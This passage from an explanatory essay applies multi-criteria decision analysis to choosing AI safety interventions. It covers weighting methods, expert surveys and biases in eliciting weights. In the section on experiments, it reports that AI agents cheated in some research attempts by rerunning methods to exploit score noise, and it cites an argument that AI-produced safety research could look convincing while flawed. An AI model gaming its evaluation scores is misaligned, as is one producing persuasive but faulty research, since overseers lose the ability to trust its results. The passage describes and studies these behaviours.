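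An analyst who assumed that the values of the goals add up might rescale 0.3 and 0.2 proportionally to weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The moderate policy would then score 0.50 and the strict one 0.60, so the analyst would recommend the policy the citizen likes less.

The plain test from *Multi-criteria analysis* would miss this mistake. The citizen can score safety without knowing anything about availability, because they value a half-safe model exactly halfway between the least safe and the safest at every level of availability. But moving from the worst to the best level of safety is worth 0.3 when nobody can use the models and 0.8 when everybody can. To catch the problem, the analyst has to ask what each goal would be worth alone and check whether the two values add up to the value of having both.

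Keeney studied an early case of this kind at the blood bank of Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The two goals were to avoid running short of a patient's blood type and to avoid throwing away blood past its use-by date. Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered the blood and found that the goals satisfied utility independence. Even so, according to *Multi-criteria analysis*, the nurse's preferences needed a more complicated function than a weighted sum. The nurse had an arts degree and no scientific training, yet Keeney thought the questioning went very smoothly, which suggests that ordinary citizens could answer such questions too.

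The form of the equation can also change the winner in the four-option example. Suppose the citizens' panel says that half the available value comes only from doing well on several goals at once. Its constants might then be 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, which keep the old proportions but add up to 0.5, and k works out at about 7.14. Dividing the scores in the table by 100 and treating them as utilities, the sum for audits is:

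1 + 7.14U = (1 + 2.5 × 0.6)(1 + 0.714 × 0.6)(1 + 0.357 × 0.4) ≈ 4.08

That gives audits U ≈ 0.43. The waiting period, which does well on only one goal, gets 0.35. Incident reporting gets 0.32 and voluntary policies get 0.08. Audits now rank first for the panel, although the scores and relative weights have not changed. The panel's earlier preference for the waiting period therefore holds only if its members think each goal is worth the same whether or not the others are met.

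### Survival

Survival is a special case because most other goals matter only if people are alive. If 0 on the catastrophe scale meant that everyone dies and 100 meant that everyone lives, the developers' weights would give a score of 70 to a future with very fast development and no everyday harm that ends in extinction. A future in which everyone survives, but with slow development and a lot of everyday harm, would score 30. Hardly any developer would agree with that ranking.

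Abbas discusses cases where the worst level on any one attribute makes the whole outcome worthless, as might be true of health and spending money for a patient choosing a cancer treatment. Multiplying the utilities captures this, because a zero on any attribute makes the product zero. For AI, extinction would make fast development worthless, but being alive would still have value if development were slow. A suitable formula multiplies the probability of survival by the value of the world the survivors would live in.

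Whether the choice between adding and multiplying matters in practice depends on how much the options differ in risk. If the four interventions all leave the chance of extinction between 1 and 2 per cent, the chance that people will be around to benefit from the other goals is 98 to 99 per cent whichever option the government picks, so adding and multiplying give almost the same ranking. If voluntary policies left the chance of extinction at 50 per cent, adding would give them full credit for speed, even though there would be only an even chance of anyone being around to benefit from it. People who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore need different formulas, even if they have the same values. Keeney accepts the simple forms as approximations where the conditions nearly hold, and suggests using different forms for different ranges of the attributes.

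*Multi-criteria analysis* has two simpler remedies. One is to merge goals that depend on each other. Deaths from catastrophe and injuries from everyday harm could both count as lost years of healthy life, leaving two goals to weigh instead of three. The other is to set a minimum score for a goal, reject every option below it, and score the rest as before. If the government in the example required a score of at least 50 for preventing catastrophe, only audits and the waiting period would remain. Developers and regulators would then both prefer audits, while the panel would still prefer the waiting period.

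A minimum score gives a clear rule, but it makes the decision depend heavily on one number. If the minimum were 50, an option that scored 49 would be rejected however well it did on the other goals. Someone also has to choose the minimum before anyone can measure the risk accurately.

### Goals counted twice

A list of goals can also count the same thing twice. Abbas distinguishes goals that people value directly from goals that matter only because they contribute to something else. A house buyer who cares about the total cost of a home should not also score the cost of maintenance, because the total already includes it. But if the buyer also takes pride in a house that is cheap to maintain, low maintenance cost is a goal of its own.

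Counting a goal twice raises its weight without anyone deciding to. Suppose the citizens' panel listed "fewer complaints about AI" as well as "preventing everyday harm", weighted each at 0.2, and scored every intervention the same on both. The weights would then add up to 1.2, and once they were rescaled to add up to 1, the waiting period's score would fall from 70 to 58. Audits would stay at 58, tying with the waiting period, which had been the panel's clear favourite.

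This error is easy to make in the debate over the pace of AI development. Many people want slower development because they think it makes catastrophe less likely. If they scored "slower development" as a goal alongside "preventing catastrophe", a waiting period would get credit twice for one benefit. Others may want slower development apart from its effect on catastrophe, perhaps to give workers time to adjust, and for them it belongs on the list of goals.

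*Multi-criteria analysis* suggests a way to tell whether two goals are separate or count the same thing twice. Its example is a drug company comparing two compounds that cost the same and would earn the same, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values medical need for more than the money it brings in. The panel can similarly ask whether it would care which of two interventions came first if they prevented the same harm but one produced fewer complaints. Similar scores on two goals do not by themselves prove double counting. The UK government advises analysts to keep goals whose scores rise and fall together unless one clearly causes the other.

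### Interventions that work only together

The effects of interventions can depend on each other even when the goals do not. A waiting period may achieve little unless someone tests the model during the wait, and auditors may find more problems if incident reports show them where to look. A multiplicative utility function does not solve this problem, because it describes how much people value results, and the difficulty here is predicting them.

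Analysts also cannot score a package by adding up the scores of its parts. Audits and a waiting period, for example, would together score 160 out of 100 for preventing catastrophe. Even a sum below 100 would be meaningless, because 0 represents the worst of the four options rather than doing nothing. When a government can choose several options, the Government Analysis Function recommends scales on which 0 means an option is worth no investment.

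The safest approach is to treat each package as a separate option and estimate its effects directly. Four interventions make 15 packages, counting each intervention on its own, so three goals would need 45 scores. Ten interventions would make 1,023 packages. Analysts can reduce the work by scoring only packages that someone has proposed, such as Amodei's combination of a waiting period with outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Software can search through more packages and apply simple rules, such as excluding one intervention whenever another is included. It cannot represent all the ways interventions affect each other, so people who know the interventions still have to discuss the packages it picks.

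## Where the scores for AI interventions come from

All twelve scores in the four-option table are invented. A government that wanted to use the method would need real ones, and those for development speed would be the easiest to find. The law sets the length of a waiting period, and regulators could time a few audits. For everyday harm, they could count fraud reports or complaints about bad medical advice before and after a rule takes effect, although other changes during that time could also affect the counts.

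Interventions are hardest to score on preventing catastrophe, because nobody can observe how much an intervention lowers the probability of one. Analysts can ask experts to judge the effect, or they can measure a proxy that can be observed sooner.

### What experts think works

In August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed experts on 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). They invited 303 people who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 76 finished the survey. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, mass-casualty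 weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias.

The table gives the share of experts who agreed. Each range runs from the risk where a measure had the least support to the risk where it had the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
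| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Uuk and colleagues single out the first three, but their lead is narrow. The 76 experts were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a figure of 62 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The lowest support for whistleblower protections was also higher than the lowest support for audits. The ranking also depends on the question asked. When the experts picked the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included audits.

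These percentages cannot be used directly as scores, because they show how many experts expect some benefit, not how large a benefit they expect. If 90 per cent of experts think one measure would cut a risk by a hundredth, and 60 per cent think another would cut it by half, the first measure gets the higher percentage even though the second would prevent far more harm.

Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to imagine favourable conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. This keeps the answers comparable, but several participants objected that a measure's effect depends heavily on those conditions. The answers also can't be used to score voluntary safety policies, whose main weakness is that nobody has to follow them. Nor can they be used for the speed column, because the questions left out cost. Uuk and colleagues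 warn against reading agreement as support for adopting a measure.

Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, about half the proportion among those invited. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. A developer who disliked the result would have an easy reason to dismiss it, though neither fact shows that the answers are wrong.

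In the 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated the size of harms instead of rating their agreement. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

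They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to deal with those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 22% | 12% |
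| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18% | 11% |
| Developers or states racing to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |

Specialists in each risk gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10 per cent, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do.

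The difference between the two columns is the effect of a whole package of interventions, so it cannot provide a score for each one. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the package short, without specifying its contents, because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would steer the answers. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. A fall of ten points could mean that audits achieve seven and incident reporting three, or the reverse. The falls were generally largest for the risks that started highest. These risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or a high number may only have further to fall, and we cannot tell from the study which explanation is right.

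Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones governments should adopt, or how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They suggest a separate Delphi study for that. To fill the catastrophe column, such a study would have to ask about the 2024 survey's specific measures in the 2025 survey's format. For example, it would ask for the chance of a catastrophe by a given date if the law requires outside audits and changes nothing else, and the chance if the law does not require them.

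### How often experts agree

Even a well-designed survey would report averages, which can hide how often two experts would choose differently. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience were recruited to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

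Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only among judgements that researchers said they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time.

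The 77 per cent figure, which people are likely to quote, comes from pairs chosen because one proposal looked clearly better. A government comparing audits with incident reporting may well face one of the close calls that the filter removed. The researchers also worked fast, with 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Policy experts with months to study four interventions might agree more.

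The reasons for disagreement are more useful than the percentages. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to other cases | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
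| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Doubt about how far a proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The first two rows are the disagreements about effects and weights that divide the parties in the pacing dispute. A single overall score mixes them, so a reader who sees a 2 and a 4 can't tell whether the two researchers expect different results or want different things. Misreadings and confusing texts, nearly a quarter of the total, are easier to fix, by writing clearer descriptions and checking that people understand them.

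Analysts short of experts could have language models fill in the scores, but the models that Baig and colleagues tested in August often disagreed with the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched them on 60 per cent of the pairs, and nearly all the others could not be distinguished from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Some of the failures clearly came from giving too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although the models' instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on that.

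### What experiments can measure

Analysts do not have to rely on opinion when a test can detect the outcome. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already cover, including deception, power seeking, leaking private information, making claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train each behaviour out of a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

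The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model behaves well in 40 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to perfect behaviour. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results (for three tests, the cube root of their product). A method that scored zero on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

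A high score could still mean only that a method was fitted to those particular tests. To check for this, Chen and colleagues held back one test for each behaviour that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the behaviour in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over. Improvement across several different proxies is therefore much stronger evidence than a large improvement on one, which may be the paper's most practical finding for anyone who wants to use proxy measures as evidence.

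The common scale also made it possible to compare AI agents with human researchers. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those an agent had rerun the same method in the hope that noise would raise its score.

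There is good evidence that this kind of research reduces known faults in small models, but turning that evidence into a score for preventing catastrophe takes two more estimates. Suppose a research programme halves the rate of deception on the tests. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain would survive in real use, or how much of the risk of catastrophe comes from deception of the kind the tests detect, so an analyst has to rely on opinion for both. If the analyst puts them at 50 and 30 per cent, the programme would cut the total risk by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5 per cent. Another analyst who put them at 20 and 10 per cent would get 1 per cent.

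Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not check whether the gains last when a model is trained much further on other tasks. They also point out that new or rare faults have no tests, so the agents have nothing to improve. The evidence is therefore stronger for the everyday-harm column, where invented claims and leaked data are themselves the harm, than for the catastrophe column, which may depend on faults nobody has seen yet.

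The post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls for more "number-go-up tasks" in safety research, meaning problems with an easily checked numerical answer. frmsaul accepts that people must still decide which numbers are worth raising, and says it is hard to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau et al., 2026) argues that AI systems' research on such questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not. A funder that scored research programmes by how convincing their results looked would rate this flawed research highly.

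Measuring the effect of a law is harder still, because a law works through other people's decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Anthropic's Mythos model was about as capable, or slightly more so. Anthropic held Mythos back, whereas OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Outside testers can measure what a model can do, but how much an audit reduces risk depends on what the company or the regulator does with the findings. The score for audits should include that response, which a test of the model cannot measure.

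### When a doubtful score changes the choice

A government can leave some scores imprecise, but it needs to know whether any score in the plausible range would change its decision. In the four-option example, audits score 60 for preventing catastrophe and incident reporting scores 20, but reporting scores 40 points higher than audits on each of the other two goals. Reporting therefore scores higher overall than audits for any group that puts less than half its weight on preventing catastrophe, however that group divides the rest.

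Suppose better evidence raised the audits' score to 80. They would then be 60 points ahead on catastrophe, and reporting would win only if

60w < 40(1 − w)

where w is the weight on catastrophe. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is exactly the regulators' weight, and their totals for the two options tie at 64. The next table gives each group's total for audits at three possible scores, with the other numbers unchanged.

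| Group | Audits at 40 | Audits at 60 | Audits at 80 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 44 | 50 | 56 | Incident reporting, 66 |
| Regulators | 48 | 56 | 64 | Incident reporting, 64 |
| Citizens' panel | 44 | 58 | 72 | Mandatory waiting period, 70 |

The same uncertainty affects each group's choice differently. If audits score 80, they overtake the waiting period as the panel's first choice, and the regulators become indifferent. The developers would choose reporting even if audits scored 100, because that would raise the audits' total only to 62.

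The table also suggests who should fund better evidence. Suppose the score for audits is equally likely to be 40 or 80. The average is 60, so a panel choosing now would take the waiting period, worth 70. If it could learn the score first, it would choose audits at 72 in one case and the waiting period at 70 in the other, for an average of 71. The research is therefore worth one point to the panel but nothing to the regulators, because neither result would give them a better option than reporting.

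Using the wrong kind of evidence can be more misleading than using uncertain evidence. Respondents to the 2024 survey judged whether each measure would help, not how much, so its ranking is not a ranking of effects. An analyst who treated it as one would score incident reporting at least as high as audits on the catastrophe goal. Because reporting already scores higher on the other two goals, no set of weights could then put audits ahead.

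For the developers, the score that matters is the speed of audits, which the government can measure. Audits would tie with incident reporting if their speed score rose from 40 to 72. On the example's scale, auditors would have to finish in about 25 days instead of 54, and a few trial audits would show whether they can.

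## Turning a group's priorities into weights

The weights in the four-option example are also made up. To replace the developers' 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 with real figures, an analyst would have to question developers. The answers would be nearly useless as weights if the analyst asked the obvious question of how important each goal is to them.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. The same person would turn down a job that paid ten Finnish marks more than the others if it was otherwise worse. Salary can matter a great deal in general but hardly at all in a particular choice, because the offers barely differ in pay. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, go further and refuse to answer direct questions about importance, which they regard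 as meaningless.

Asking stakeholders "How important is safety?" fails for the same reason. Nearly everyone, including developers, would say "very", and the analyst would still not know whether they would accept a 90-day waiting period for the amount of safety it would add.

### Swing weighting

The UK government tells its analysts to ask about swings instead. A swing is the move from the worst to the best level that the options offer on a goal. The Government Analysis Function suggests imagining an option that is worst on every goal. In the example, this would be a law that leaves the risk of catastrophe as high as voluntary policies do, leaves as much everyday harm as the waiting period does, and still delays every new model by 90 days.

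The analyst asks the developers which goal they would move to its best level if they could move only one. They choose speed, so that swing gets 100 points, and they compare the other swings with it. If cutting the risk of catastrophe as far as the waiting period does is worth 60 per cent as much to them as removing the delay, it gets 60 points, and if the swing on everyday harm is worth 40 per cent as much, it gets 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for catastrophe and 0.2 for everyday harm. The analyst asks for the order before the numbers because people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings.

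British officials set weights in a "decision conference", a workshop of at least half a day with a trained facilitator. The facilitator tries to get agreement on each weight, records any remaining disagreements, and later tests whether they would change the result. In the British guidance's example, raising one goal's weight from 50 to 60 per cent moves the second-placed option into first, by 83 points to 82.5. The group also checks whether the ranking is roughly what it expected. This can catch mistakes, but it also lets people adjust the weights until their favourite wins.

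Swing weights are harder to set for AI than for most decisions, because people have to know how big a swing is before they can value it. Suppose the waiting period cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That swing is a hundred times as large as a cut from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent, but both look the same on the 0–100 scale. If the analyst doesn't state a figure, each participant will assume one, and the weights will mix what people value with what they expect to happen, which the method is meant to keep separate. The analyst could avoid this by asking for weights under each of several stated figures.

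### Other ways of asking

| Method | What analysts ask | What the weight means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important is each goal, from 0 to 100? | A general attitude to the goal |
| Swing weighting | How much is this swing worth compared with the biggest one? | The relative value of the swing |
| Trade-off weighting | How much of one goal would you give up for the full swing on another? | The same, worked out from a point of indifference |
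| Analytic hierarchy process (AHP) | Which of these two goals is more important, and by how much, from 1 to 9? | A ratio of importance, usually without reference to the swings |
| Best-worst method | Which goals matter most and least, and how do the rest compare with those two? | Much the same as in AHP, from fewer questions |
| Choice experiment | Which of these complete options would you choose? | A rate of exchange estimated from many choices |

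Trade-off questions are the most demanding. An analyst might ask regulators to compare two imaginary laws that do equally well on everyday harm. The first causes no delay but does nothing about catastrophe, while the second causes a 90-day delay and cuts the risk of catastrophe as far as possible. The analyst then makes the second law gradually less effective until the regulators have no preference between the two. If that happens when the second law achieves half of the possible cut in risk, speed should get half the weight of catastrophe, which matches the regulators' weights of 0.2 and 0.4.

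In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare every pair of goals. If the citizens' panel says that catastrophe is three times as important as everyday harm, and everyday harm twice as important as speed, then catastrophe should be six times as important as speed, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the panel instead says that catastrophe is nine times as important as speed, software calculates the weights that best fit all three answers and reports how badly the answers conflict.

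This check is useful, but the scale limits what people can express. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, note that the highest possible weight in AHP is 0.75 with four goals and 0.5 with ten. Scores stop at 9, so with ten goals, one that beats each of the others by 9 to 1 gets 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. A citizen who thinks preventing extinction matters more than the other nine goals combined therefore cannot express that view.

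Comparing every pair of ten goals takes 45 comparisons. The best-worst method takes 17, because people compare the other goals only with their most and least important ones. *Decoding Beyond the Algorithm* (Koster, 2024) used it in a case study of AI systems that detect financial fraud, with representatives of groups that included AI developers and regulatory experts. Priorities differed between the groups. The six main headings were policy, technical, organisational, social, financial and legal. It is hard to picture the worst and best levels of something as broad as "legal".

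In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between complete options, and the analyst infers the weights from their choices. One option might be a law with a 60-day delay and a larger cut in risk, and the other a law with a 10-day delay and a smaller cut. Suppose the choices imply that people would accept 12 days of delay for each tenth of a percentage point off the risk. If the government's options differ by half a percentage point of risk and 90 days of delay, the difference in risk is worth 60 days of delay, so the weights are 0.4 for risk and 0.6 for delay. If a new set of options differs by the same half point but only 30 days, the analyst can recalculate the weights without asking anyone again.

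These methods can give the same person different weights. Pöyhönen compared five of them and concluded that people limit themselves to the numbers a method suggests, and that those numbers often reflect little more than the order of their priorities. Someone who starts at 100 for the top goal might write 100, 90, 80. Someone who starts at 10 for the bottom goal might write 30, 20, 10. Both sets of numbers rank catastrophe first, everyday harm second and speed third. But in the four-option example, the first set puts incident reporting ten points ahead of audits, and the second makes them tie. The panel's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 follow the same order but put the waiting period first.

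*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) found this kind of dependence on the starting point among university students choosing a mode of transport. The degree of bias differed between swing weighting, which starts high, and a method that starts from the least important goal.

### When an option drops out

Weights that were right for one set of options can be wrong for another. Suppose an official assigns weights of 0.45 to catastrophe, 0.45 to everyday harm and 0.10 to speed. Incident reporting then scores 62 and audits score 58. Before the vote, ministers rule out another option, the waiting period. This changes nothing about reporting or audits, so the official should still prefer reporting.

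But the waiting period had set one end of every scale. Without it, audits are the best option on catastrophe and the worst on speed, and voluntary policies are the worst on everyday harm. If the analyst stretches the scales to run from 0 to 100 again, audits score 100, 50 and 0 on catastrophe, everyday harm and speed, and reporting scores 33.3, 100 and 66.7. With the old weights, audits beat reporting by 67.5 to 66.7.

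The old weights no longer apply because the swings have narrowed. The swing on catastrophe now covers only 60 of the original 100 points, so its weight should fall from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. By the same calculation, the weight on everyday harm becomes 0.36, since its swing covers 80 points, and the weight on speed becomes 0.06, since its swing covers 60. Dividing each weight by their total of 0.69 makes them add up to 1 again.

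| Situation | Weights (catastrophe, everyday harm, speed) | Outside audits | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four options | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 58 | 62 |
| Waiting period dropped, old weights kept | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| Waiting period dropped, weights adjusted | 0.39, 0.52, 0.09 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

Experiments suggest that people asked for new weights would adjust them too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes and had people weight the attributes by two methods. The weights changed less than the theory requires under both methods. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean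 of 0.34.

The way analysts ask for weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. On the same index, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. This is probably the best argument for the British rule against simple weighting, although even the highest score left about a fifth of the adjustment undone.

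People also neglect ranges outside the laboratory. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind-farm study in which a participant weighted one point of public acceptance on a ten-point scale seven times as heavily as a €117 million difference in investment costs. The participant may have meant this, but it seems more likely that they were comparing "public acceptance" with "cost" in general, without considering the ranges.

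Adjusting the weights only partway is often good enough. In the example, reporting comes first again once the official moves about an eighth of the way from the old weights to the correct ones. Monat agrees that the error often leaves the decision unchanged, but finds it dangerous when options are close together on a heavily weighted goal. He gives the example of a buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. Stretching that $200 difference across the whole scale makes the cheapest car win, even though the most expensive one has better fuel economy, performance and style.

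A group comparing AI interventions could easily make the same mistake. If four interventions would reduce the risk of catastrophe by almost the same amount, the scale would stretch the tiny, unreliable differences between them to 100 points. If the group had called reducing this risk "very important", it would multiply those differences by a large weight.

Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at levels the decision maker would consider terrible and excellent, so that they don't move when options are added or removed. Fixed scales would have kept the official's totals at 62 and 58 after the waiting period dropped out. Monat would then use ordinary importance weights, whereas several earlier researchers combined fixed scales with swing questions. Using swing questions looks more reliable, because someone asked how important safety is may not have the ends of any scale in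 mind.

### Splitting a goal into parts

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less when the researchers derived weights from judgements of whole options.

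Four later or parallel studies in Marttunen and colleagues' review also found differences between split and unsplit goals, and telling people to avoid the bias did not reliably remove it. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen) found that dividing a goal could either raise or lower the weight an individual gave it. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn that averages over large groups tend towards even weights and do not describe anyone in particular. If three people each put 0.8 on a different goal and 0.1 on the other two, the average is a third for each goal, which matches nobody's weights. But a government that uses a group's average weights will still get the bias in that average, whatever the members think individually.

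The four-option example shows how much splitting a goal could matter. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a group gives every item on its list the same weight. With three goals, catastrophe counts for a third of the total. If the analyst splits catastrophe into engineered diseases, cyberattacks and loss of control, the list has five items and catastrophe counts for three-fifths. The table is based on the assumption that each part has the same scores as the goal it came from.

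| List of goals | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Mandatory waiting period | Voluntary safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three goals | 53 | 67 | 33 | 40 |
| Catastrophe split into three | 56 | 48 | 60 | 24 |
| Everyday harm split into three | 56 | 80 | 20 | 32 |
| Speed split into three | 48 | 72 | 20 | 64 |

Splitting the catastrophe criterion moves the waiting period from last place to first. Splitting the speed criterion leaves reporting first but brings voluntary policies within eight points of it.

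### The drift towards equal weights

Few people give every goal exactly the same weight, but some may start from equal weights and not adjust them enough. There is less evidence for this than for the other two errors. Fox and Clemen's 2005 experiments, which are often cited for it, were about probabilities. As Marttunen and colleagues explain, people in such studies tend to start by spreading probability evenly over the possibilities they see, and it isn't clear that the finding carries over to weights.

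Jacobi and Hobbs applied the idea directly to weights in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). They built a model in which people start with equal weights within each part of the list and then adjust too little towards what they really think. According to Marttunen and colleagues, Jacobi and Hobbs's results supported the model.

As a simplified example, suppose the citizens' panel moves only 60 per cent of the way from equal weights to its true weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It will report about 0.55, 0.25 and 0.19, and audits will beat the waiting period by 56.1 to 55.3, although the panel's true weights favour the waiting period by 12 points. An analyst who knew the 60 per cent figure could calculate the true weights. But the analyst can't work out that figure from one set of answers, because a panel whose true weights were 0.55,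 0.25 and 0.19 would give the same answers if it reported them accurately.

Marttunen and colleagues looked for the bias in 96 sets of weights from real environmental and energy planning decisions. The lowest weight on a main goal averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5 per cent of the sets were close to equal. They conclude that these results don't support the bias. The results do show that people with a stake in a decision don't simply divide the points evenly, but they can't rule out a partial shift toward equal weights, since the panel's distorted weights of 0.55 and 0.19 are also clearly unequal.

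### Which corrections help

People neglect ranges less when they are shown the ranges and asked about swings or trade-offs. Deriving weights from judgements of whole options also reduces this neglect, as von Nitzsch and Weber found when they compared a regression procedure with direct ratios. Deriving weights this way also makes splitting somewhat less of a problem. In one experiment, Pöyhönen found that people who understood the method better showed smaller biases.

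These corrections have drawbacks. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the most important goal more weight than the other two methods did, and nobody can say which result was more accurate because there are no true weights. Analysts can be more confident that range neglect and splitting are errors. In both cases, the same person gives conflicting answers to questions that should have matching answers, so at least one must be wrong, even if we don't know which.

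None of the corrections makes the choice of goals neutral. A developer who wanted speed to count for more could propose separate entries for new medicines, economic growth and the race with China, and a campaigner for a ban could list each route to catastrophe separately. Both would appear to be simply thorough.

A group can weight the main headings first, then divide each heading's weight among its parts. This stops a heading from gaining weight just because it has many parts, but it can leave each of those parts with too little. Marttunen and colleagues compared the smallest and largest branches of goals in 103 sets of weights, and in 71 per cent the average part in the smallest branch had more weight than the average part in the largest. Under this procedure, someone who wanted compliance costs to count would do better to ask for a separate heading than to add detail under "speed".

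A long list also leaves less weight for each goal. In the cases with more than twenty goals, over two-thirds of the goals had a weight of 0.05 or less. If a government turned the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues into 24 goals, their average weight would be about 0.04. Half a dozen minor risks could then together outweigh the one that worried people most.

The wording of a goal can also affect its weight. In 77 per cent of 124 sets of weights, environmental goals got more weight than economic ones. People may feel it is more respectable to care about nature than money, but the organisers had also invited many participants who were worried about the environment and few who would have to pay. People can also give proxy measures too much weight. In a 1987 experiment on pollution control that Marttunen and colleagues cite, people overvalued emissions compared with the illnesses that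 emissions cause. A panel might similarly overvalue a model's score on a safety test.

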